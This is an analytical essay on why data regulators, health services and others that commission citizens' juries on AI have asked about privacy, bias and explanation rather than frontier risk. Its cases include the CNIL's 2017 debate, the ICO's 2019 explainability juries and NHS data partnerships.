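# Why data regulators, health services and city governments commission AI deliberations on privacy and bias

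## How a commissioner's remit becomes the question put to citizens

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public issue, discuss it and give advice on it. Organisers usually pick the members by lot, so that the group resembles the wider population in traits such as age, sex and income. In a citizens' jury, some 12 to 40 people hear witnesses over several days and answer a set question. A citizens' assembly is larger, often 50 to 150 people, and runs for longer. Juries began in the United States in 1974 and drew partly on the German "planning cells" of the 1960s, according to *Do consumer voices in health-care citizens' juries matter?*. They have since become the most common form. *Key trends* (Česnulaitytė, 2020) covers 282 mini-publics that public authorities in member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used between 1986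 and October 2019, and 115 of them were juries or similar panels.

Some public bodies have put questions about artificial intelligence to groups like these. Most of the best-known exercises dealt with present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use, such as loss of privacy, biased decisions and unexplained refusals. Few took up frontier risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose systems (frontier AI) through misuse, loss of human control or uncontrolled self-improvement. This may be because the bodies behind the exercises had duties over data, health, policing or equality and asked about those subjects, but that is only a guess so far. Testing it requires knowing how an institution's duties become the question put to a jury, and that question can narrow at several stages.

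### From the order to the reply

The commissioner is the body that orders a deliberation, sets its question and receives the advice. The funder, which may be the same body, pays for it. A contractor recruits the participants and designs and runs the sessions; in Česnulaitytė's collection, private firms did this work in 37% of cases and non-profit organisations in 29%. Two OECD texts describe how this arrangement should work. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* (Chwalisz, 2020) sets out eleven principles drawn from nearly 300 exercises, and *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* (2022) explains the process to officials in ten steps.

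The question put to citizens starts with a decision the authority has to make. The OECD advises authorities to involve citizens only when that decision is still open, citizens can help solve the problem, senior leaders intend to use what they hear, and it is "possible to act on the advice". An official who follows this looks for a suitable problem within the authority's own responsibilities, so matters that belong to another authority never come up. The guidance also suggests that officials facing a broad problem ask which smaller problems within it the public could help with. This is sensible for a cycling plan, but with AI it can turn a question about where the technology is going into one about when a hospital must explain a computer's recommendation.

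The budget also limits how long citizens can deliberate. Česnulaitytė puts the average cost of a jury at about €67,000 and of an assembly at about €1.8 million, though cost data were available for only 72 exercises. Chwalisz asks for at least four full days in person unless the organisers can justify less. A commissioner who can afford only two days has a reason to choose a question that citizens can deal with in that time.

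A commissioner can turn its remit directly into the question, as South Korea's national health insurer did when it held a jury on dental implants in March 2014. The insurer wrote the main question itself and hosted the day in its own meeting room in Seoul, according to *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service*. The organisers told jurors that their task was to recommend an acceptable scope of coverage. In the morning, three expert witnesses spoke about the insurer's finances, the procedure, and coverage and its cost. The jury's advice went to a separate committee for the final decision. Given that question and those witnesses, it is hard to see how the jurors could have discussed anything other than implants and the insurance budget.

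The academics who organised a Scottish jury in June 2017 played a smaller part in running it. They wanted to know whether research access to an archive of newborn babies' blood samples would be in the public interest, and on what conditions. *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot* describes how a steering group oversaw the materials and found witnesses, a panel of patients and members of the public reviewed the materials, and the polling company Ipsos MORI handled recruitment, facilitation and analysis. The researchers only gave evidence or observed. These arrangements protect the balance of the argument but have little effect on the question, which had been settled before the jurors arrived.

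The commissioner can narrow the deliberation further when it approves witnesses and materials. Chwalisz would limit this by letting participants choose some of the experts they hear and giving an arm's-length co-ordinating team the final decision on how the process runs. She also wants participants to have the final say on the wording of their recommendations. The commissioner should then respond in public and report on whatever it accepts. Even an honest response can narrow the result. If a regulator receives twelve recommendations and three are in effect addressed to parliament, it can act on nine and acknowledge the rest, but those three will have no effect unless someone in parliament takes them up.

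Writing about Ireland's citizens' assemblies, Saintraint (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* that evaluators should examine these governance choices as well as the quality of the discussion. Evaluators who look only at the sessions will miss the largest cuts to the agenda, which happen before the first session.

### What a public body may ask, and what it can afford to ask

Practitioners often use the word "remit" for the question itself. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define it as the prompt that scopes the decision. In public administration, a remit comes before the question and covers the matters on which a body has a duty or power to act. Law sets it for statutory bodies, and a charter or policy sets it for others. From here on, "remit" has only this administrative sense, because the issue is how far a commissioner's remit determines the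 question put to citizens.

A legislature creates a statutory body by passing a law that lists the body's functions. Unlike a private person, who may do anything the law does not forbid, a statutory body may do only what some law allows. Legislatures also vote money for specific purposes, so an official who signs a contract must be able to name the function it serves. If none fits, an auditor or a court can treat the spending as unlawful. An OECD chapter on the systemic challenges of citizen participation puts the general idea mildly, saying that institutions should use their powers "within the bounds of their delegated authority".

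These limits are somewhat flexible. Most bodies may also spend money on activities that help them carry out their functions, including research and consultation, which is why a regulator can hold a jury at all. In England, the Local Government Act 1972 gives councils a supporting power of this kind, and the Localism Act 2011 went much further by letting them do anything an individual may do, with exceptions. Ministries tend to have more freedom than single-purpose regulators. A data protection regulator could easily defend a jury on how firms should explain automated decisions, but it would struggle to defend one on whether governments should limit the training of ever larger AI models. It might still argue that the second question falls within its remit because the training data includes personal data.

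Good practice also narrows the question, independently of any legal limits. Chwalisz's principle on purpose calls for a clear task, "linked to a defined public problem", phrased as a neutral question in plain language. Her principle on accountability calls for a public commitment to respond to the recommendations or act on them. Together, these principles imply that a commissioner should avoid questions to which it has no power to respond usefully. The OECD is concerned that participation that has no effect disappoints the people who gave up their time and reduces their trust in government. A data regulator that follows the guidance strictly will therefore convene a jury about data, and the narrowness of the question may show that the regulator did its job properly.

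The OECD, however, also lists identifying issues as a stage at which authorities can involve citizens, before any proposal exists, and counts mini-publics among the ways to share agenda-setting. Only a few standing bodies work this way. Česnulaitytė notes that a permanent mini-public in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, can choose its own subjects or take up those that citizens or the government propose. Ovadya and colleagues rank arrangements by how much power an authority hands over. At the lowest level that gives citizens any part, which includes the ordinary commissioned jury, the authority decides when to call a process, chooses the scope and interprets the result.

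A commissioner's remit limits what it may ask citizens, and funding affects which of the permitted questions it does ask. Suppose a city with broad legal powers wants to consult residents on several aspects of AI but has no budget for it, and a charity concerned about biased policing offers to pay. The city will then probably hold a jury on biased policing. If the charity were instead concerned about loss of control over advanced AI, its money would allow the city to hold a jury on that subject, but a regulator whose founding law concerns personal data still could not. Chwalisz asks organisers to disclose who paid, which lets outsiders look for such influence, though outsiders still cannot see which exercises never took place for lack of funding.

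### Pressure and framing

Commissioners sometimes try to influence the process. In interviews given in 2021 and 2022, professional organisers of mini-publics described authorities that argued over the choice of witnesses or tried to change the participants' final report. One recalled an authority that threatened to withhold payment until it got its way. Many said they could push back, and one had walked out of a contract. Organisers have a professional interest in appearing firm, so their confidence should be treated with some caution. Some also described a limit that pushing back did not remove. One cited a deliberation on climate change that closed down any discussion of whether economic growth should remain the default aim.

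Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, offers a theory of that limit. A "deliberative frame", in his account, is the context of meaning in which participants first meet an issue. It defines what the issue is about, what is at stake and which options exist. Once in place, it also suggests a cause, somebody to hold responsible and a remedy. Barisione looks for frames in the title of the briefing materials and in their choice of facts, options and arguments. He also looks for a more general "meta-frame" in the organisational setting, which includes the identity of the promoter and sponsors, the location and the selection of witnesses. On this view, the commissioner's identity helps frame the issue even before participants read the briefing materials.

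Barisione's test case is Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 deliberative poll (a survey of people before and after they discuss an issue). It brought 367 citizens from 27 countries to Brussels for two days, and opposition to a higher retirement age fell from 66% to 42%. The briefing opened by presenting an ageing population as a cost to the economy, and both facts it supplied were demographic. It looked fair because it set out arguments for and against each option in facing columns, but only the last four of its 18 arguments touched on justice, hardship or personal risk. Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration, drafted the briefing and co-ordinated the event. Barisione acknowledges that his method cannot separate the effect of the frame from the effect of good arguments, which would take an experiment, and that research on the size of framing effects is very uncertain.

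More usefully for the case of AI, Barisione argues that a frame can govern a deliberation even when the procedure has no formal flaw, no participant is aware of the frame and no promoter meant to tilt the result. If a jury on AI meets in a data regulator's offices, with privacy lawyers among the witnesses and a briefing that begins with personal information, AI will still look like a problem of handling data, even if everyone behaves impeccably. His remedy is to bring in rival frames, since adding arguments for and against within the same frame leaves that frame in place. He suggests that organisers begin by asking "in what different terms might this topic be thought about?" A commissioner with a narrow remit, however, may be unable to act on some of the answers.

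### Five explanations and what each predicts

A commissioner's remit is only one possible explanation for why deliberations on AI have kept to present harms. The general record of deliberations gives it some support. In Česnulaitytė's collection, the subjects vary with the level of government. Local exercises deal mostly with planning and infrastructure, national ones with technology, the environment and health, and the few international ones almost entirely with the environment. We would expect this pattern if authorities asked about their own responsibilities. But this is weak evidence, because the collection covers exercises held for public decision-making and so cannot show what other kinds of commissioner would have asked.

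The funder's preferences may also explain the choice of question, as may a pending decision. A body with guidance to finish or a system to buy wants advice on that, even if its remit would allow other questions.

Timing may also explain the focus on present harms. Before 2023 few public bodies had any duty concerning frontier AI, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute only in November of that year. This explanation overlaps with the one about remit, but they differ for charities and companies, which need no statutory duty to ask about frontier risk. These commissioners could have raised it well before 2023 if missing duties were the obstacle, but would have kept to present harms if hardly anyone was thinking about it.

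The last possible explanation is that people find it easier to discuss a refused loan or a hospital record than a system that does not exist yet. OECD guidance on meaningful participation separates "everyday" policymaking, where citizens contribute as experts by experience, from "fundamental" issues that call for a different effort. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, which reports on two British juries about explaining AI decisions, describes the method as particularly effective when a question depends on a trade-off between values. But deliberation on slow and distant problems has grown. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* draws on 733 cases from 1979 to 2023 and names the environment and other long-term issues as the main subjects. In 32% of the cases collected in 2023, citizens worked on the green agenda. This is evidence that mini-publics can handle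 more than immediate concerns, though a case filed under "environment" may well have been about something local, such as bus lanes.

The five can be told apart by changing the commissioner and keeping the subject, AI, the same.

| Explanation | What should happen when the commissioner changes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal remit | The question moves with the new body's duties, whoever pays | A body with duties over frontier AI, or very broad powers, still asks only about privacy and bias |
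| Funder's preferences | The question stays put if the funder stays, and moves if the funder changes | One funder pays several commissioners, and each asks about its own field |
| Pending decision | The question follows whatever decision is open; two bodies facing the same decision ask much the same thing | Exercises with no decision in view are just as narrow |
| Date | Little changes among public bodies before 2023; frontier risk appears afterwards, as duties do | Public bodies asked about frontier risk early, or new duties bring no new questions |
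| Ease of concrete cases | Nothing much changes, because every commissioner drifts towards familiar examples | Ordinary participants deal competently with remote or abstract risks |

The topics participants raise unprompted are also evidence of why some subjects are left off the agenda. If jurors asked about medical records keep bringing up machines that escape human control, that subject cannot have been left out because concrete cases are easier to discuss.

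The explanations are hard to tell apart because they usually apply to the same cases. A data regulator might pay from its own budget for a jury to advise on guidance it must publish next year, about decisions that people have already met at the bank. The remit, the funder, the pending decision and the ease of concrete cases could each explain the jury's question, and so could the date if the year is 2019. Such a case shows that the remit explanation is possible but does not favour it over the others. The informative cases are those where some of the explanations do not apply, because the money comes from outside, no decision is pending, or the commissioner has no statutory remit.

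## Data regulators: the French debate of 2017 and the British juries of 2019

A data protection regulator enforces the law on how organisations collect and use information about people. If what citizens discuss depends on the remit of the body that commissions the deliberation, a data regulator should ask them about personal data and the decisions organisations make with it. France offers a partial test of this idea, because in 2016 its parliament gave the national data regulator a duty well beyond data protection. The British regulator had no comparable duty, and it had guidance to write when it commissioned two citizens' juries on AI in 2019.

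### A wider duty for the French regulator

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) enforces France's 1978 data protection law. The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 also gave it the task of leading reflection on the ethical and social questions raised by changes in digital technology, as Demiaux and Si Abdallah explain in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* (2017), the CNIL's report on the debate that followed. That description does not limit the task to personal data. The precedent was the national ethics committee for the life sciences, which France set up in 1983, a year after the birth of the first French test-tube baby. In both cases the state wanted a public body to consider a fast-moving technology before the law was settled.

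Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then the CNIL's president, admits in the preface that many people questioned the new responsibility and asked what entitled a data regulator to speak about ethics. She answers that the CNIL could act as a focal point but not claim a monopoly. She argues that digital technology touches too many parts of life to be left to a small expert committee.

The CNIL chose algorithms and AI as its subject for 2017 and asked other organisations to hold events and report back. When it launched the debate that January, it justified the format by saying that digital ethics concerns everyone, and reported that seventeen partners had already joined (CNIL, 2017). By October there were sixty, including an insurance federation, the Ministry of Culture and trade unions for managers. They held 45 events, 27 of them in Paris, and about 3,000 people attended. CNIL's *Mode d'emploi à l'usage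 des partenaires du débat public*, a guide for these partners, lists health, employment, education, finance, justice, security and the media among the possible sectors. Because the partners organised the events, the CNIL had less control over the question than a commissioner usually has. It kept control of the final report, and Demiaux and Si Abdallah concede that writing it involved choices.

### The citizens' day in Montpellier

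Specialists spoke at most of these events, so the CNIL added a day for ordinary citizens. It was held in Montpellier's town hall on Saturday 14 October 2017, from 10 am to 5 pm, with support from the city and its metropolitan authority. According to the CNIL's *Concertation citoyenne sur les enjeux éthiques liés à la place des algorithmes* (2017), the call for participants went out through the press, social media, neighbourhood councils and a fair for local associations. The organisers expected 40 people and 37 came.

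All 37 participants had volunteered, and they did not mirror the population: 62% were men, 37% were managers or professionals, and only two (5%) were under 25. The day was therefore not a mini-public, and it was also much shorter than the four days Chwalisz asks for.

Five professional facilitators ran the sessions. In the morning, participants moved between videos, games about algorithms and a space for discussing social issues, and then heard a talk on ethics and regulation. After lunch they split into four groups, and each spent two hours on one case: medical decision support, recruitment, personalised online content, or APB, the software that allocated university places to French school leavers at the time. Each group listed opportunities, fears and recommendations. The other groups then rated the recommendations as favourable, indifferent or unfavourable.

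Participants did not choose these four cases, all of which concern systems that process personal data. Even when a written brief raised broader questions, it applied them to the specific case. The health brief described IBM's Watson, which compared patients' records with cancer research to suggest treatments. One of the brief's four proposed issues for discussion was how far people should allow a machine to develop its own working criteria. This could have led to a general discussion of human control over AI, but here it concerned a doctor's relationship with a diagnostic tool.

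The participants' recommendations went beyond the cases and included measures that a data regulator can recommend but not enact. In the recruitment case, 97% favoured leaving the final decision to a human, and 84% wanted an independent body to test algorithms before sale, as happens with medicines. The internet group's call for public education in digital technology won unanimous support. A law to protect whistleblowers had 97% support, and public action against the dominance of a single platform such as Google had 94%.

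The CNIL also measured opinion at the start and end of the day. The share of participants who saw algorithms more as a source of error than as reliable rose from 23% to 32%. Demiaux and Si Abdallah take this as a sign that people became more aware of the risks as they learned. But only 32 people completed the full evaluation, so the rise amounts to about three people and is very weak evidence.

### What the new duty added, and what the CNIL left out

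The final report, published on 15 December 2017, recommends that France teach ethics to everyone in the "algorithmic chain", from designers to citizens, and make systems easier to understand by strengthening existing rights and organising mediation with users. Under its recommendations, designers would build systems that serve human freedom, and companies would strengthen their ethics functions. The state would set up a national platform to audit algorithms and would encourage research on ethical AI, including a large participatory project in the public interest.

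The debate went beyond two limits of French data protection law. Demiaux and Si Abdallah write that the law covers algorithms only when they use personal data and their results apply directly to people, and that it protects individuals and deals with effects on groups only indirectly.

In insurance, for example, people pool their risks partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. An insurer with detailed data on behaviour can sort its customers more finely and charge high-risk people more, or refuse them. The pool could then collapse even if every customer had consented to the use of their data. The report treats this as a collective harm, alongside the effect of targeted political advertising on democratic debate. It also cites the writer Cathy O'Neil, who imagines turning the rules she follows for her children's meals into a program. The program would be harmless in one household, but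 if millions of families used it, it could push up the price of some foods and ruin the producers of others, without processing any personal data. The report's principle of *loyauté*, roughly fairness towards the people an algorithm serves, therefore applies whether or not personal data is involved.

The new duty seems to have widened the report's agenda, though not everything in the report depended on it. The 1978 law already restricted decisions made by machines alone, gave people a right to information about an algorithm's logic, and stated that computing must not harm "human identity". The report's chapters on delegated decisions and on identity could have grown out of those clauses. Its discussion of collective effects is harder to derive from them, and so is its passage on autonomous weapons, about whether killing should remain under direct human control even in war.

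The wider scope did not include what people now call frontier risk. Demiaux and Si Abdallah state that the report leaves out "strong AI", meaning systems that might become completely autonomous and even turn against humans. They link the idea to Hollywood, Frankenstein and the public statements of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They write that the most eminent computer scientists are sceptical of it, and name Jean-Gabriel Ganascia as a French example. Some critics, including Ganascia, saw talk of strong AI as a way to avoid more serious problems already posed by existing systems. The report's examples of these problems are discrimination and the protection of personal data.

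Legal remit does not explain the omission of strong AI, because a duty to reflect on the social questions that digital technology raises could easily have covered it. The reliance on the expert opinion of 2017 fits the explanation from date. But the choice of examples also suggests that the data regulator's established work affected its sense of what was urgent, even after parliament had allowed it to look further.

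The partners' behaviour also suggests that the debate's focus may reflect its date, or the ease of discussing concrete cases. According to the report, they showed little interest in speculative subjects such as transhumanism, although unions, insurers and civil associations had no data protection duties to limit them. But they were responding to a data regulator's invitation, and its guide suggested familiar sectors.

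As part of the debate, a managers' union, the CFE-CGC, surveyed 1,263 of its members. Of these, 63% feared the loss of human control, while 50% feared excessive collection of personal data, the subject that the CNIL exists to regulate. Many respondents may have been thinking of software taking over hiring rather than of AI in general, since most of the other findings that the report gives from this survey concern recruitment.

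### From an industrial strategy to a question for jurors

The question that British jurors answered in 2019 originated in an independent review of how to expand the UK's AI sector, published by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti in October 2017. To encourage the uptake of AI, the review recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining "processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". In April 2018 the government, in its AI Sector Deal, an agreement to support the industry, told the same two bodies to write guidance "to assist in explaining AI decisions". The new wording left out processes and services before any jurors had been recruited. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, published in 2019, quotes both versions.

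The task's origin also influenced what it took as given. Hall and Pesenti wanted explanations because these would help organisations adopt AI. A project with that purpose is designed to work out how to explain automated decisions, and gives its organisers little reason to consider whether organisations should automate them.

The task suited the ICO because it enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR does not mention AI, but several of its provisions, as they stood in 2019, bore on automated decisions:

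- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine takes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law does permit such decisions, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result.
- Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to know that such decision-making exists, to receive meaningful information about the logic involved, and to learn what consequences to expect.
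- Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation after the decision.
- Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact in advance when its use of personal data is likely to create high risks for individuals.

A recital helps to interpret the law but is not binding in the way an article is. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, and firms that wanted to comply could not easily tell what they had to provide. The ICO and the Turing Institute tried to answer this through Project ExplAIn.

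To gather the public's views, the ICO worked with the Greater Manchester Patient Safety Translational Research Centre, which was already studying what people thought of AI in healthcare. The University of Manchester hosted the centre, and the National Institute for Health Research supported it. The ICO and the centre commissioned the juries together, and *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from the Manchester health research group HeRC, lists both as funders. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a British company, organised the juries with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method.

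### How the commissioners' interests entered the design

Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days, the first in Coventry from 18 February 2019 and the second in Manchester a week later. The Jefferson Center describes the recruitment as random selection, but by its own account people responded to radio, newspaper and job advertisements. The organisers chose jurors from these applicants to match the 2011 census for England by gender, age, ethnicity and education. They also asked applicants how comfortable they felt about fully automated decisions, and matched the spread of answers to a national survey. These were reasonable precautions against selecting mostly enthusiasts, though people who answer advertisements may still differ from those who don't.

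On the first two days jurors heard an introduction to the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a lawyer's account of data protection, and a speaker for each side of the argument. On the third and fourth days they considered four imaginary cases: a hospital diagnosing strokes, a company shortlisting job applicants, the health service matching donated kidneys to patients, and a police force choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each case the organisation could choose one of three systems.

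| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full | 25 |
| B | 85% | Partial | 15 |
| C | 95% | None | 5 |

As the last column shows, a hospital that chose A over C could explain every diagnosis but would make 20 more mistakes for every 100 patients. The figures were the same in all four cases, so any difference between jurors' choices for strokes and for job applications had to come from the setting.

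This design reflects data protection law. "Full", "partial" and "none" are possible answers to a question that Articles 13 to 15 leave open, which is how much a person should learn about the logic of a decision. Each of the four cases concerns a decision with serious effects on one person, the kind that Article 22 covers. The police case strictly belongs under a separate part of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, which the ICO also enforces. The ICO's own examples of an AI decision are a loan and an invitation to a job interview, and the second was one of the four cases. Rhiannon Webster, the legal witness, spoke specifically about data protection.

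The health partner's interests explain much of the rest. Two of the four cases take place in the National Health Service. Accuracy matters in any automated decision, but it is the main concern for a centre that studies patient safety, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. Andre Freitas argued for putting accuracy first and Alan Winfield for putting explanation first, so each commissioner's main concern had an advocate. Afterwards, the ICO presented the exercise as research on AI decisions across the economy, while HeRC described it as conversations about AI in healthcare.

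This derivation is inferred from the published design, but it also helps explain what was missing. None of the three systems left the decision to a person, although Article 22 largely concerns the right to have one involved. No case considered what AI might do beyond individual decisions. Barisione's warning about arguments for and against within a single frame applies closely here. Freitas and Winfield disagreed about which of two properties of a decision system mattered more, and neither would have helped a juror who doubted that this was the right question.

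The British exercise was narrower than the French debate, as the legal remit explanation predicts, since the ICO had no general duty to lead ethical reflection. But the ICO also had guidance to finish, whereas the CNIL had no particular decision in front of it, and the bodies that commissioned the British juries also paid for them. A pending decision or the funders' preferences could therefore explain the narrower question put to jurors just as well. The British documents also show that ministers assigned the subject to the ICO because it already regulated automated decisions, and that the ICO asked citizens about it only afterwards, so the remit had its effect partly by attracting the assignment.

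### What the jurors chose

In the two health cases, most jurors chose System C, which was the most accurate but gave no explanation. In recruitment and criminal justice, they tended to choose System A or B, accepting more mistakes in return for explanations. The ICO does not give vote counts, so the size of the majorities is unclear from its account, though HeRC writes that both juries strongly favoured accuracy in healthcare.

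The jurors judged the need for an explanation by what a person could do with it. Stroke patients need fast and correct treatment and cannot change the medical facts behind a diagnosis, whereas a rejected job applicant can challenge the decision or improve the next application. In the police case, jurors wanted explanations as proof that the system was unbiased. No juror thought that every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted explanations where a human decision-maker would not normally give any.

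HeRC also records that jurors at first felt that AI was putting people out of work, that hackers could exploit it, and that "the robots might take over". They asked what would happen if a system that nobody could explain began to go wrong, and whether anyone would know. During the discussion they realised that banks and dating apps already used AI, and they came to see its benefits too. HeRC presents this as learning, and some of it surely was, since a person who knows AI only from films learns something from hearing how a bank uses it.

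But the programme included no witness on robots and no case in which the fear about them could matter, so the fear did not disappear because jurors had examined it and found it weak. Their question about undetected failure was serious, and researchers who study the control of advanced systems ask a very similar one. Jurors raised it before the cases dominated the discussion, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary people think only of concrete, familiar harms. The evidence is thin, since HeRC does not report how many jurors shared the worry or how long they spent on it.

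### An artificial trade-off and the guidance that followed

The ICO admits that the choice it gave jurors may have been a "false dichotomy". Some experts argue that developers can explain highly accurate systems, even if this takes more work. If so, jurors did not have to give up explanations to avoid mistakes. The ICO knew of this objection when it designed the juries. It kept the trade-off to simplify the task, make the systems clearly different, and learn what people thought of accurate but opaque systems, which it expected to become more common.

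The British regulator then asked practitioners about the jurors' views. In March 2019 data scientists, senior executives, and data protection officers and lawyers met at three round tables in London. Some executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse, and that the real obstacles were money and staff time. This further weakens the premise of the juries, because if explanations mainly cost money, jurors should have weighed them against budgets rather than against misdiagnosed patients. Several jurors had mentioned cost unprompted.

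Other participants wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves as the patient whom the system misdiagnosed. The ICO accepts that its wording may have encouraged jurors to think as members of the majority for whom the system gets it right. It also accepts that it may have overstated the accuracy of some systems and that it left out their robustness, meaning how well they cope with unusual conditions. These caveats matter particularly for the health result, which shows what people choose when an explanation means 20 extra errors in 100. It is much weaker evidence of what they would want if explanations required a larger software budget instead.

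The juries were also of limited help to the ICO in writing its guidance. Jurors had said when explanations mattered, but nobody had asked them what an explanation should contain or whether it should come before or after the decision. Despite these limits, the juries did find that people want different things in different settings. The ICO proposed to make context one of the principles of its guidance and to list types of explanation that organisations could choose from. It also suggested that people who could not follow a technical account might prefer to know how somebody had checked that the system was safe.

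The ICO and the Turing Institute published the finished guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in May 2020, several months later than planned. It describes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data behind it, its fairness, its safety and performance, and its effect on individuals and society. Organisations can choose the types that suit a particular decision, much as the jurors had wanted more explanation from an employer than from a stroke unit.

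The jurors' favourite remedy was public education, which was harder to accommodate because guidance that tells organisations how to explain their decisions could not add AI to the national curriculum. On the last day, jurors suggested ways to build confidence in AI decisions. Education or public awareness accounted for 40% of the suggestions and six of the ten that they ranked as most effective. They mentioned schools, television and social media, and when they said who should act, they most often named the government. The ICO replied that it would consider how the guidance and its wider work on AI could help to inform the public. Jurors and policymakers met again at a workshop in May 2019.

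## Health services: patient data and medical AI

The patient-safety centre that co-commissioned the 2019 British juries had a say in the cases put to jurors, according to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Health services have also commissioned their own deliberations, mostly about patients' records. Unlike a data regulator, a health service holds the records itself, wants to do more with them, and depends on patients to keep confiding in their doctors.

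### Why legal permission was not enough

In England, doctors owe patients a duty of confidentiality under common law, which judges have developed case by case. Data protection law applies separately, so an organisation can comply with one and still breach the other. A doctor may share a patient's information if the patient agrees, a statute permits it, or the public interest is strong enough to override the duty. For treatment, the law usually takes agreement as implied, since a patient referred to a kidney specialist expects the specialist to see their blood tests. The case for implied agreement weakens as the use moves further from the patient's own care. Much then depends on what patients would reasonably expect, so public attitudes have some bearing on the law.

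Care.data, a scheme to collect information from the records of general practitioners (GPs) across England, failed even though it had a statutory basis. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up an information centre that could receive data on individual patients from GP surgeries. *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation* describes how the scheme would use anonymised data by default, without asking patients for consent, while an advisory group would consider requests for identifiable records. One stated aim was economic growth, which the planners hoped would follow if England became the natural place to do research on health services. Patients could opt out, but the leaflets sent to 26.5 million households did not mention care.data directly, so patients could miss what they were about.

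The NHS suspended the scheme in February 2014, within weeks of its launch, after patients and doctors objected. Kelsey (2014), the director responsible, conceded in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing* that patients needed more time to learn about the scheme, its benefits and their right to object. This implied that the problem was a lack of information.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, thought care.data's problems went deeper than poor communication. An activity has a "social licence" when it meets society's expectations, which can go beyond the law. They argue that people cooperate with research when they see it as voluntary, reciprocal, free of exploitation and directed at the public good. Care.data gave patients weak grounds for trust and unsettled the role they expected their GP to play. It was also unclear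 whether the scheme was a public good, and a better leaflet would not have settled that. Their argument applies earlier studies of why people join particular research projects to a scheme that enrolled everyone by default, so it is an interpretation of the public's anger, not a measurement. It does fit the kind of record involved, since *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* points out that a GP may know a patient for decades and hold information on several generations of the same family.

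In September 2015 the government asked Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health and care, to review data security and consent. She proposed an opt-out that went further than the one planned for care.data, and NHS England closed the scheme in July 2016. In the ministerial statement published as the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, the government said it remained "absolutely committed" to the benefits of sharing information. The NHS therefore still wanted the data but had to find terms patients would accept.

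On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of the AI company DeepMind. It covered about 1.6 million partial records, with identifiable details of people treated in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The trust wanted to test a system that would alert staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, because it had not told patients enough and they "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. It asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit.

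All of these demands concern the handling of data. Other bodies were responsible for judging whether the alert worked, and whether it worked less well for some patients than for others. The app applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning. The case still became one of Britain's best-known controversies about AI in medicine, and it entered public debate as a dispute about privacy.

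### A jury on fair terms

*Foundations of Fairness*, published in March 2020, examined what the NHS should ask for when outsiders use its data. Understanding Patient Data, a programme hosted by the medical research charity Wellcome, led the work with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which another charity, the Nuffield Foundation, had set up to study the social effects of data and AI. The government also had an interest in the answer, and an official from its Office for Life Sciences addressed the jurors on film.

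The organisers ran three juries, in Taunton, Leeds and London, alongside a survey. *Foundations of Fairness*, Connected by Data's case study of the exercise, reports that jurors received £250 each. The opening presentations made clear that jurors were "not deliberating on whether or not data access partnerships should exist". They were to assume that the partnerships existed and consider how to make them fair for everyone concerned. The data was information that the NHS routinely collects as it treats people.

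A juror who thought that no company should see patients' records could therefore argue only for strict conditions. The organisers had a practical reason for this limit. In July 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care had published five principles for data partnerships. The second was that NHS organisations should "agree fair terms", but it did not define fair terms. Ministers had decided that partnerships would go ahead, but they could still use advice on fairness. Neither charity had a legal duty to stay within that policy, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's purpose covers AI in general. The organisers seem to have chosen the subject more to influence an open decision than to fulfil anyone's statutory remit.

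The jurors accepted partnerships, but with conditions. They wanted the benefits to reach patients across the NHS, including those whose local hospital had not signed a contract. They also wanted the NHS to be open about its agreements and to give the public some say in them.

### What the NHS did with the answer

The recommendations could go to the Centre for Improving Data Collaboration, which the Office for Life Sciences had committed to in 2020 and which would advise health organisations on partnerships (NHS England, *Why we are here*). A year after publication, the health minister Nadine Dorries told Parliament that the centre was working with Understanding Patient Data to put the findings into practice. She said the centre would also report every year on the partnerships it had supported (Dorries, 2021, *NHS: Medical Records*).

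That same month the two bodies brought together hospital trusts, charities and research centres to discuss public involvement. Murphy and Banner, in *Understanding best practice on patient and public engagement for data partnerships*, report that many of these organisations already consulted patients, though often only in reaction to events. Some patient groups had votes on boards, while others only gave advice. The same people tended to take part repeatedly, and ethnic minorities were under-represented. Murphy and Banner promised a "Value Sharing Framework" for summer 2021.

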